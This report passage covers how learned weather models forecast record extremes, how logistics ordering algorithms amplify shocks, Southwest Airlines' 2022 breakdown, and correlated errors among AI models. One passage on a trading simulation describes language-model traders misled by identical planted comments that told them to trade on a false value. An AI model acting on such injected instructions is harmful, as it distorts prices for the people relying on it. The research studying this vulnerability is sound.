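The left side is the inward force from the fall in pressure towards the centre, expressed as the slope of *Z*, the height of a surface of equal pressure. The right side is the sum of the outward forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. *V* is wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, *g* is gravity and *f* is a number that depends on latitude. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but the fully trained version's errors were about as large as those of the version trained without strong storms. Building the balance into the network might therefore make its storms more realistic without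 improving its forecasts of unprecedented ones.

The experiment covers one kind of weather and one fairly old model, which the researchers chose partly because training it took little compute. They expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more models without retraining any of them. They looked for moments in 2018 and 2020 that were hotter, colder or windier than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break the record at hundreds of neighbouring grid points, so these records are not separate events.

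The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The pattern was the same in 2018 and with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went past the old record. A model that never forecast above an old record of 38°C would show the same pattern, because it would be 1 degree too low on a 39°C day and 4 degrees too low on a 42°C day. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". HRES also underestimated heat and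 wind records, but by much less.

### Why training on average error flattens extremes

Part of the explanation is the objective. Many learned models train to minimise the average squared error, and a model that does this well forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that when the weather looks a certain way five days before, the temperature reaches 30°C four times out of five and 40°C the fifth time. The average squared errors of three possible forecasts are:

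- 30°C: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 10² = 20
- 32°C: 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16
- 40°C: 0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 0² = 80

A forecast of 32°C gets the best score, although that temperature never occurs and the forecast is 8 degrees too low on the 40°C day, which matters most. HRES instead calculates one possible future from one starting state, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C, though not always on the right date.

Even if the outcome were certain, the network would have no training examples above the old record, so its forecasts for hotter weather would depend on how the patterns it fitted to past cases happen to extend. A physical model's equations still apply at 42°C, though its approximations for clouds and soil may work less well.

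It matters which cause is stronger, because an ensemble can correct errors from averaging over uncertain outcomes but not necessarily errors from a lack of extreme examples. If averaging were the only cause, learned models should trail HRES most on record-breaking events in long forecasts, when uncertainty is greatest. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short forecasts, which suggests that a lack of extreme examples is the stronger cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because they scored HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, and this probably helped HRES most in the first days.

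### Misses and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues mostly measured errors on days when a record really occurred. This favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms fall on other days and aren't counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The researchers discuss the problem and also ran other tests. In one, they kept only cases where HRES and GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

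Zhang then helped to examine the issue more fully. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022. Their figures for heat, averaged over forecasts of one to ten days, work out as follows for every 100 records that occurred:

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
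|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. It ranked first on a score that did not count false alarms. On another score, which counted a false alarm up to three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models in longer forecasts.

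Which model is more useful depends on how much a precaution costs compared with the loss it prevents. Suppose a city acts on every forecast of record heat, each precaution costs *C*, and each record the city isn't warned about costs *L*. For every 100 records, it would pay 152*C* + 47*L* with HRES and 38*C* + 73*L* with Aurora. HRES is cheaper when a precaution costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents (114*C* < 26*L*). Opening a few cooled public halls might meet that condition, while closing every factory for a day probably would not. Messori and colleagues cite a study of AIFS and HRES that found the same pattern for forecasts of extreme temperature and wind.

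The city could also act whenever Aurora's forecast came within a degree or two of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly similar amounts of information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather the weakest, so this approach could catch many of the missed records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after statistical adjustment, learned models had more potential than physical ones in most cases. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the warning threshold, HRES beat GraphCast at every setting. The studies used different years and methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap better thresholds could close.

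### Whether newer models do better

Both studies of record-breaking weather tested models that issue a single forecast. Wessel and colleagues compared two newer DeepMind models that produce ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. A record again meant any value above the 1979–2017 maximum.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physical ensemble's Brier score for records by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

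A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physical ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019, reduced its misses to 9–16%, as few as WeatherNext 2. Many of the misses therefore came from a regular bias that weather services already know how to correct. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than WeatherNext 2 because it now predicted records too often.

The results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in ECMWF's operational analyses for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The new models clearly beat the physical ensemble when checked against the operational analyses, but the results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physical ensemble was better on some scores. Thermometers at 5,778 stations provided a more independent check. On records at those stations, WeatherNext 2 beat the physical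 ensemble by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead.

This is good evidence that newer models handle record heat better, although it comes from a single year. It doesn't contradict the hurricane experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, so a global model has many similar days in its training data, but FourCastNet was trained without strong tropical storms from any ocean. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems with events beyond the training data.

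Progress on cyclones is uneven. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. It forecast position better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But like GenCast, it still underestimated peak winds in short and medium-length forecasts, where the physical ensemble was closer to ECMWF's analyses. Additional training on those analyses, which contain stronger winds than ERA5, had not removed the bias.

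Learned models may also forecast extreme cold less well than extreme heat. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examined AIFS forecasts of two heatwaves and two severe American cold spells. AIFS barely underestimated the intensity of the heat but greatly underestimated that of the cold, possibly because ERA5 contains fewer examples of the processes behind cold extremes.

Four events are too few to settle the point, and case studies can conflict. For the Texas freeze of February 2021, Messori and colleagues cite one study in which Aurora fell behind the GFS as forecasts got longer, and another in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES at several forecast lengths. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) gives researchers a common set of high-impact events to reduce such disagreements. Its first tests covered AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a later version of FourCastNet, so the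 newest ensemble models have been tested less in this way.

### Adding extremes and combining models

If the training data lack extreme events, developers could add simulated ones alongside the real data, as the climate scientist Michael Pritchard told Fast Company Middle East. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method called ensemble boosting. Researchers restart a physical model from a point shortly before an extreme event, make tiny changes to the starting state, and look for runs in which the event becomes stronger.

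Sun and colleagues are more cautious. Giving rare events extra weight in training helps only if the data contain some, so it does not help with gray swans. Simulated hurricanes from a physical model would obey physical laws, but developers would still have to place each one in realistic surrounding weather. Learned models could produce extra storms with less computation, but when Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had shown that such a model could create realistic extremes beyond its training data.

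*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) partly answers that objection. It describes StormGen, a rainfall model that generates possible storms for estimating flood risk. StormGen's developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, then had the model generate 32 versions of each missing storm. Many were as long and intense as the real ones. However, StormGen was given the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. A forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme without that instruction, so the test better supports using StormGen to create training examples than to issue warnings.

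Hybrid forecasting combines learned and physical models. The simplest kind uses machine learning to correct a physical forecast, as the statistical correction did for ECMWF's ensemble. In another kind, a learned model predicts the large-scale winds, and a physical model kept close to those winds calculates the details. For a hurricane, this could combine a more accurate track with a more realistic estimate of strength. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids delivered some of the largest and most consistent improvements in the studies they reviewed. Hybrids still need testing on gray swans, because if the learned part fails to predict a dangerous storm, the physical part could miss it too.

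Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep funding physical models and run them alongside learned ones. The case for this is stronger than a comparison of forecasts suggests, because a service that shut down its physical model to save money would need another source of starting states, and over time the field would have fewer new analyses for training learned models.

Sebastian Engelke, who worked on the study of records, wants every new model to go through the same test. This takes fairly little computation because researchers can use existing forecasts. Withholding events from the training data takes much more, because the model has to be retrained. Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, each taking about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models need more computation. Neither Wessel and colleagues nor Chalumeau and colleagues retrained a model in this way, so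 their results do not show how WeatherNext 2 would forecast a hurricane stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (2026), Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues designed a controlled test for heavy rain, using events that the models have not trained on.

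## How logistics algorithms amplify shocks

Each firm's orders feed into its supplier's forecasts, so one unusual week at a shop can grow into a much larger disturbance at the factory, even if every program along the way works as designed. Logistics software can also fail more obviously, when conditions change faster than its data is updated or when events use up the spare stock, equipment and staff.

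### From a forecast to a delivery

Suppose a shop sells about 100 packs of nappies a week and waits two weeks for a delivery. One program forecasts demand, and its developers usually try to minimise the forecast error. A second sets the safety stock, the extra packs that cover forecast errors during the wait. A third places the order, often by an order-up-to rule:

target = L × m + z × s

order = target − (stock in the shop + stock on the way)

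*L* is the lead time in weeks, *m* is forecast weekly demand and *s* is the typical error in the forecast for the whole lead time. The value of *z* sets how often the stock will cover demand. With *z* at 1.28, it will do so about nine times out of ten if the errors follow a normal distribution. If *s* is 30, the target is 2 × 100 + 1.28 × 30, or about 238 packs. With 150 packs in stock or on the way, the shop orders 88.

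A routing program then decides which of the supplier's lorries visits which shops and in what order, to minimise distance or driving time within limits on loads, working hours and delivery slots. It can't check every route, because a lorry with 10 stops has about 1.8 million possible round trips and one with 20 has more than a billion billion. Most programs start with a reasonable plan and keep swapping stops as long as the swaps shorten it.

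Finally, someone has to drive the lorry or fly the plane. An airline's crew-scheduling program starts from a list of lawful work sequences, called pairings, each of which takes a crew through several flights and back to its base. It then solves

minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ, with exactly one chosen pairing covering each flight,

where cⱼ is the cost of pairing *j*, and xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't.

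Each program takes the previous one's output as given. The routing program will deliver the 88 packs whether or not the shop needs them. Unless its designers require spare pilots, the crew program will leave them out because they cost money and cover no flight.

### Why correct rules make orders swing

Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect* that executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought its Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders varied even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect. Its main causes include ordering in batches, price promotions and shortages, when shops ask for more than they need because they expect the supplier to ration its stock.

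Forecasting and lead times are enough to cause it on their own. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out by how much. Suppose the shop forecasts demand by averaging its last *p* weeks of sales and keeps its safety stock fixed. Each week it replaces what it sold and adds any change in its target. The average changes because the latest week enters it and the week *p* weeks earlier drops out, so the order is

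q(t) = (1 + L/p) × D(t − 1) − (L/p) × D(t − p − 1),

where *D* is weekly demand. If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variance of orders compared with the variance of demand is

Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a minimum if the shop also updates its safety stock. For a two-week lead time and a five-week average, it comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12.

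If sales rise from 100 packs to 150 for one week and then return to 100, the shop responds to the busy week by ordering 170 packs, 150 to replace what it sold and 20 because its forecast has gone up. A wholesaler and a distributor follow the same rule, so the wholesaler orders 198 and the distributor orders about 237 from the factory. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the shop's average. The shop then orders 80 packs and the wholesaler 44, while the distributor sends 18 back. The formula assumes free returns, which real suppliers seldom allow, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference.

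When three firms see only each other's orders, the minimum ratio is 2.12³, or about 9.5. With fixed safety stocks, the actual ratio in this example is about 13.5, because each firm's large orders tend to lead to small ones five weeks later, and the next firm's rule amplifies that swing. If all three forecast from the shop's sales, the lead times add up to six weeks and the ratio for the third firm is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25, or about 6.3. Sharing sales data greatly reduces the amplification, but the factory still receives orders that vary far more than sales.

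An auditor who examined one firm would find nothing wrong, as with the ten banks that all sold the same bond. If the firms never changed their targets, each would order exactly what it had sold and the swings would end, but they would run short whenever demand really rose.

Two equally accurate forecasting methods can make a retailer's orders vary by different amounts. Exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent weeks more weight, can have the same typical error as the five-week average. But by Chen and colleagues' formula, it raises the variance of orders to 2.87 times that of demand, compared with 2.12 times for the five-week average. Using a method that also estimates a trend makes orders more variable still, even when sales are steady. A retailer that chooses forecasting software by accuracy alone could make its suppliers' work harder without noticing.

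The formula exaggerates the problem for some products. When one busy week tends to follow another, orders swing less relative to demand.

### Learned ordering at Amazon and Alibaba

A learned system can take account of promotions and holidays that a moving average would miss. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, described a reinforcement learning system at Amazon, which they called the first of its kind in large-scale use. A neural network receives the history of demand, prices, costs and delivery times, and its output is an order. The reward each week is

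price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × order.

Sellers earn nothing from unmet demand, because most customers won't wait. Surveys the researchers cite found that only 15–23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase when a product was out of stock.

Experimenting with real orders would be expensive, so Madeka and colleagues trained the network on replays of historical data. They assumed that a retailer's orders don't affect demand, delivery times or prices, so they could test any ordering policy on the same data. Stock and profit are simple enough to calculate that a program can work out how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect total profit, then adjust the settings to increase it.

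The researchers first had to correct the sales records, which understate demand when a product runs out. If 30 people want a product and Amazon has 10 left, it records only 10 sales. The researchers estimated the missing demand from the number of people who viewed the product's page while it was out of stock. They report that their method outperformed other reinforcement learning methods and textbook ordering rules in simulations and in live use.

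Later systems have brought back some of the textbook theory. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built known properties of good ordering policies into their network (*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025). Xie, Hao and colleagues at Alibaba found that the performance of standard reinforcement learning depended too heavily on its training settings (*DeepStock*, 2026). Their network chooses a target stock level, and the system subtracts the stock already held or expected, as in the order-up-to rule. By October 2025, the system managed every product that Alibaba itself sold on Tmall, across more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

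*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this result as a clear advance on earlier benchmark tests, in which reinforcement learning matched good conventional rules only after extensive tuning. But the result comes from a company's account of its own system, written with academic partners.

Amazon's reward is based on the retailer's own cash, and Alibaba measures how often products run out and how long stock stays in the warehouse. Neither objective includes the swings in orders that suppliers have to deal with. Whether such a system damps or amplifies those swings depends on how quickly its target moves, because an order-up-to system adds every change in the target to its order. Orders would swing less than with a five-week average if the learned target stayed steady through temporary rises in sales, and more if it followed every rise.

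Steady orders may sometimes be the most profitable. Madeka and colleagues cite research showing that, when customers won't wait for out-of-stock items and lead times are long, ordering the same amount every week can outperform the order-up-to rule. Suppliers would then see no swings in orders.

The training method is a bigger concern. A corner shop's orders do not affect its suppliers' delivery times, but Amazon's might, especially if other large retailers increased their orders in the same week. The network is trained on a replay of the past, in which delivery times stay the same however much it orders, so its training includes no penalty for delays that its own orders would cause.

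### Language models in the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, lets researchers watch the whole supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Shipments typically take two weeks, and the players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't yet fill. Many players forget about the beer already on its way, order more, and end up with far too much.

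Some researchers use language models to imitate human players. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates players who think different numbers of steps ahead, a number experimenters can't control in people. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models could manage a supply chain themselves. Their agents played the same 25-week game 30 times.

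| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |

On average, Qwen's costs were 77% lower than those of Georgia Tech student teams, and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. Older models did much worse than the students. All three models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

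The stronger models could damp the ordinary bullwhip effect, but they also created a new kind of variation. Long and colleagues compared the orders that each firm placed in the same week of different runs. For firm *k* in week *t*, they calculated

Ψ = variance of firm *k*'s order across runs / variance of firm *k* − 1's order across runs.

A value above 1 means differences between runs grow as orders move up the chain, an effect the researchers call "agent bullwhip". With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed from one run to the next, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also widened over the weeks. Customer demand was identical in every run, so it can't explain the differences.

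A common remedy for erratic language models is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Even with 100 answers per order, the differences between runs remained large. Long and colleagues blame faulty ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods in transit. This explains why the differences grow, but a model with consistently bad habits would make the same mistakes in every run. For the differences to start, the most frequent answer must sometimes have changed from one run to another.

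A simple spending cap worked better, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, though only 3% for Qwen. Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 18%, 25% and 7% respectively. But the more advanced models did worse when they were also given five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility than when they were given the current figure alone.

The largest improvement came from further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain. This training requires cost data from all four firms, which separate companies may not want to share.

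The instability matters more for some models than others. Qwen's worst run cost less than half the student average implied by the paper's percentages, while GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than that average. Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers, since earlier studies found that the two groups play about equally well. But large retailers already use software to place orders, and a well-tuned order-up-to rule would be harder to beat than either group.

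### Demand models in spring 2020

After stockpiling in March 2020, many shoppers bought less while they used up what they had. Other changes in demand lasted for months because people were eating at home instead of in restaurants and canteens. Demand models fitted to earlier years had few examples for distinguishing temporary changes from lasting ones.

The order-up-to rule shows why this mattered. Suppose weekly demand doubles from 100 to 200 for three weeks, falls to 60 for three weeks and then returns to 100. With the same lead time and five-week average as before, the shop orders 240 in each of the first three weeks, then 44, 44 and 4. The supplier therefore sees orders fall from 240 to 4, although shoppers' demand fell only from 200 to 60. A model that treated the rise as temporary would have avoided much of this swing, so the algorithm caused this part of the failure.

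Some of the amplification also came from missing data. Once a product sells out, the sales record shows only how much the shop had, which may be far less than people wanted. Amazon can count visits to the page of a sold-out product, but a supermarket has no record of customers who looked at an empty shelf and left. Suppliers, meanwhile, could overestimate demand, because shops that expected rationing had a reason to order more than they needed.

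Thin reserves were a separate problem, because even a perfect forecast in early March could not have doubled deliveries at once if factories had little spare stock or capacity. Xie and colleagues mention an earlier machine-learning system at Alibaba designed mainly for pandemic shortages, when suppliers might not deliver full orders.

It is hard to say how much ordering software contributed to the shortages as a whole, because shops would have run out of some goods under any ordering rule. Researchers could estimate the software's share by comparing customers' purchases with the orders at each stage of the supply chain, but they would need records from many separate companies.

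### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest Airlines' schedule collapsed over Christmas 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023), the airline cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December and 2 January, affecting over two million passengers. The department imposed a $140 million penalty, which its announcement, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), describes as 30 times larger than any earlier penalty for consumer protection violations.

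The penalty was for inadequate telephone help, late notices about flights, and late or improper refunds. The department made no finding on the crew-scheduling software, and it closed its investigation into unrealistic flight schedules without deciding whether Southwest's schedules were unrealistic. Southwest settled without admitting any violation.

The fullest accounts of the cause come from Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, and Murray (2023), the president of its pilots' union. Both were interested parties testifying at a Senate hearing in February 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*.

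In Watterson's account, a winter storm stopped nearly all flights for a day or more at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of Southwest's crews are based. Crews generally work in three-day sequences, so a crew stuck in Denver on the first day also left flights elsewhere without a crew on the second and third. As the storm moved east, the airline cancelled more flights shortly before departure, and each cancellation changed more crew schedules.

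The scheduling software kept running, but staff could not keep the crews' assignments up to date, and without current assignments it could not match crews to flights. If, for example, 300 changes arrive every hour and schedulers can process only 200, after ten hours they will have processed 2,000 of the 3,000 changes. The next change in the queue will have been waiting for more than three hours, so the software will be using outdated crew assignments.

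Murray put more of the blame on the software and on years of underinvestment. One program, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. Another, SkySolver, assigned the crews, and its plans could contradict Baker's. Other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, so the fault probably lay more in how Southwest connected and used its systems than in SkySolver itself.

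In both accounts, the airline lost track of its crews and had thin reserves. Watterson said that Southwest lacked enough "winter operational resilience" and mentioned its de-icing equipment, while Murray said the airline had no extra schedulers on standby. Pilots seem to have been available. By the union's figures, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to reach other flights, and the airline flew 517 empty planes to get aircraft and crews into position.

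The recovery supports this reading. Southwest cancelled about two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December, moved its crews and planes to where they were needed, and returned to a normal schedule on the 30th. A serious shortage of pilots would not have disappeared in three days. The storm had also passed by then, so the reset doesn't fully explain the recovery.

Southwest has since spent more than $112.4 million on its control centre, including programs that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. In a new *Consent Order* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation accepted this spending in place of the last $11 million of the airline's fine. It noted that, among the ten largest American airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth in punctuality and eighth in completed flights in 2022 to third in both for the first nine months of 2025.

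It attributes the improvement to the investment, but Watterson had told the Senate that Southwest already ranked third in punctuality in January 2023, when the upgrades had barely begun. A single month is weak evidence and yearly rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so neither shows whether the new programs could clear a backlog like the one in 2022.

### The lack of recent cases

No public investigation appears to have traced a major logistics breakdown in 2025 or 2026 to a learned model, leaving aside deliberate interference such as jamming ships' position signals. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because many could go unreported. Southwest's collapse stranded two million people and drew scrutiny from a regulator and the Senate, but a retailer that orders too much can discount the surplus without telling anyone why. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they, like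 other large online retailers, omit many details of their systems for confidentiality.

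## Shared models, data and suppliers

Amazon and Alibaba build their own ordering systems, but many firms buy theirs or build them on someone else's model. Two companies that never deal with each other can fail on the same day because they depend on the same product. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, a data source or a design.

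### Why separate audits do not add up

Suppose 20 banks each use a model to forecast the share of their borrowers who will default. Each forecast is typically one percentage point too high or too low. An auditor who checks the banks one at a time finds 20 equally accurate models. The average of the 20 errors matters more for the economy, because it determines whether the banks as a group lend too much.

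If the errors of *n* systems all have the same standard deviation σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

This follows because the variance of the summed errors contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by *n*². A correlation of 0 means one bank's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means the errors always move together.

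If the errors of 20 banks are uncorrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average error has a spread of only 0.22σ, where σ is the spread of a single bank's error. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the average is 0.72σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the banks underestimate defaults by more than one point on average is about 1 in 250,000 with no correlation and 1 in 12 with a correlation of 0.5. Every model passes the same test in both cases, because an audit of one bank measures σ but not ρ, the correlation between banks' errors.

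Adding more banks barely reduces the spread. As *n* grows, the variance falls towards ρσ², so with a correlation of 0.5 the spread never drops below about 0.71σ. Statisticians also express this as an effective number of independent systems, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is about 1.9 for the 20 correlated models.

The formula leaves out any constant error that all the models share. If every model is half a point too optimistic, so is the average. A single figure for ρ can also hide a cluster of systems that fail together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers and found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

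### Three things that firms share

Systems that learn from the same data tend to have the same gaps. Most learned weather models, for example, train on ERA5. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ten models with different designs shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 60% five days ahead. The shared training data may explain this overlap, but so may the ERA5 starting conditions used for every forecast and changes in the weather that any model would fail to predict.

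Firms may also use the same model, or models from the same vendor. They then share its flaws even if their own data differ, and they may all receive the vendor's updates at about the same time. In the December 2025 report of the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues compare this with lenders' existing reliance on a few credit-scoring models. They add that discovering a fault could itself cause trouble. If lenders learn at the same time that a popular model has underestimated their losses, they may all cut lending at once.

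The third source is shared infrastructure, such as cloud services, chips and security software. Ten lenders could train different models on different data, yet run them all in one data centre. Their forecasting errors might be almost uncorrelated for years, but if the data centre lost power, every model would stop.

A firm has to know what its AI suppliers have in common before it can choose a useful backup. A second supplier is little help in an outage if both rent computers from the same cloud company, and little help against bad forecasts if both trained their models on the same records.

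### How often different models make the same mistakes

Most of the recent measurements cover language models, because public tests provide thousands of answers to compare. These measurements are relevant to narrow AI when a firm uses a language model for one defined job.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

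Some of that agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong answer may be much more plausible than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this when comparing 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how plausible each wrong answer was. On average, pairs still failed together more often than these estimates predicted. However, the adjustment removes mistakes that nearly all models make, and those would affect the most firms.

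Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to identify models that fail differently. They used file compression to measure how similar two models' writing was, because texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they adjusted for the mix of characters, the excess of shared failures was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. A firm could use this test to choose a second model without access to either model's inner workings, but nobody has yet shown that the combination would be more reliable.

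The newest models are accurate, but their errors are far from independent. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

This doesn't mean that the best models fail together most often. If two models each have an error rate of *p*, both are wrong with probability

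p² + ρp(1 − p).

Two of these models, each with an error rate of about 8%, would both be wrong roughly 5% of the time. For two of the small, freely downloadable models in the same study, which had an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, the figure is 16%. A firm that replaces weak models with strong ones should therefore see fewer joint failures. But when one strong model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so it is a poor check on the first.

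Asking more models has limited value for the same reason. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent answers, compared with about 1.1 for thirty answers from one model.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models that forecast 568 questions about real events. That figure probably overstates the models' shared flaws, because a surprising event counts as an error for every forecaster. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads would have identical errors on every toss. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors, but the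 sample was too small to rule it out.

### When similar traders help and when they hurt

The effect of correlated errors on a market is harder to determine. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading with language models, treats simultaneous selling by similar models as plausible but notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many such traders on prices.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulation. They first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared the remainders. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models.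 More capable models were more alike, though only seven were tested.

The researchers then substituted language models for traders who placed random orders. When the models received accurate information about the asset's value, prices stayed closer to that value as the models' share of trading rose. The models' similarity helped here because they all pushed the price toward the asset's value.

In another version, every model received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

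The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Giving every trader the same false story built much of the correlation into the test. Real traders use a wider range of sources. Still, a firm that tested one of these models only with accurate data would have concluded that it made the market more stable.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

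A shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, as farmers in a region may all plant one variety of wheat.

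A simplified example shows the mechanism. Two firms each have one vacancy. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's recruiters recognise the outstanding candidate half the time and otherwise rank her last, and the two teams make their mistakes independently. An algorithm recognises her 70% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm's chance of hiring her is as follows:

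| This firm uses | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

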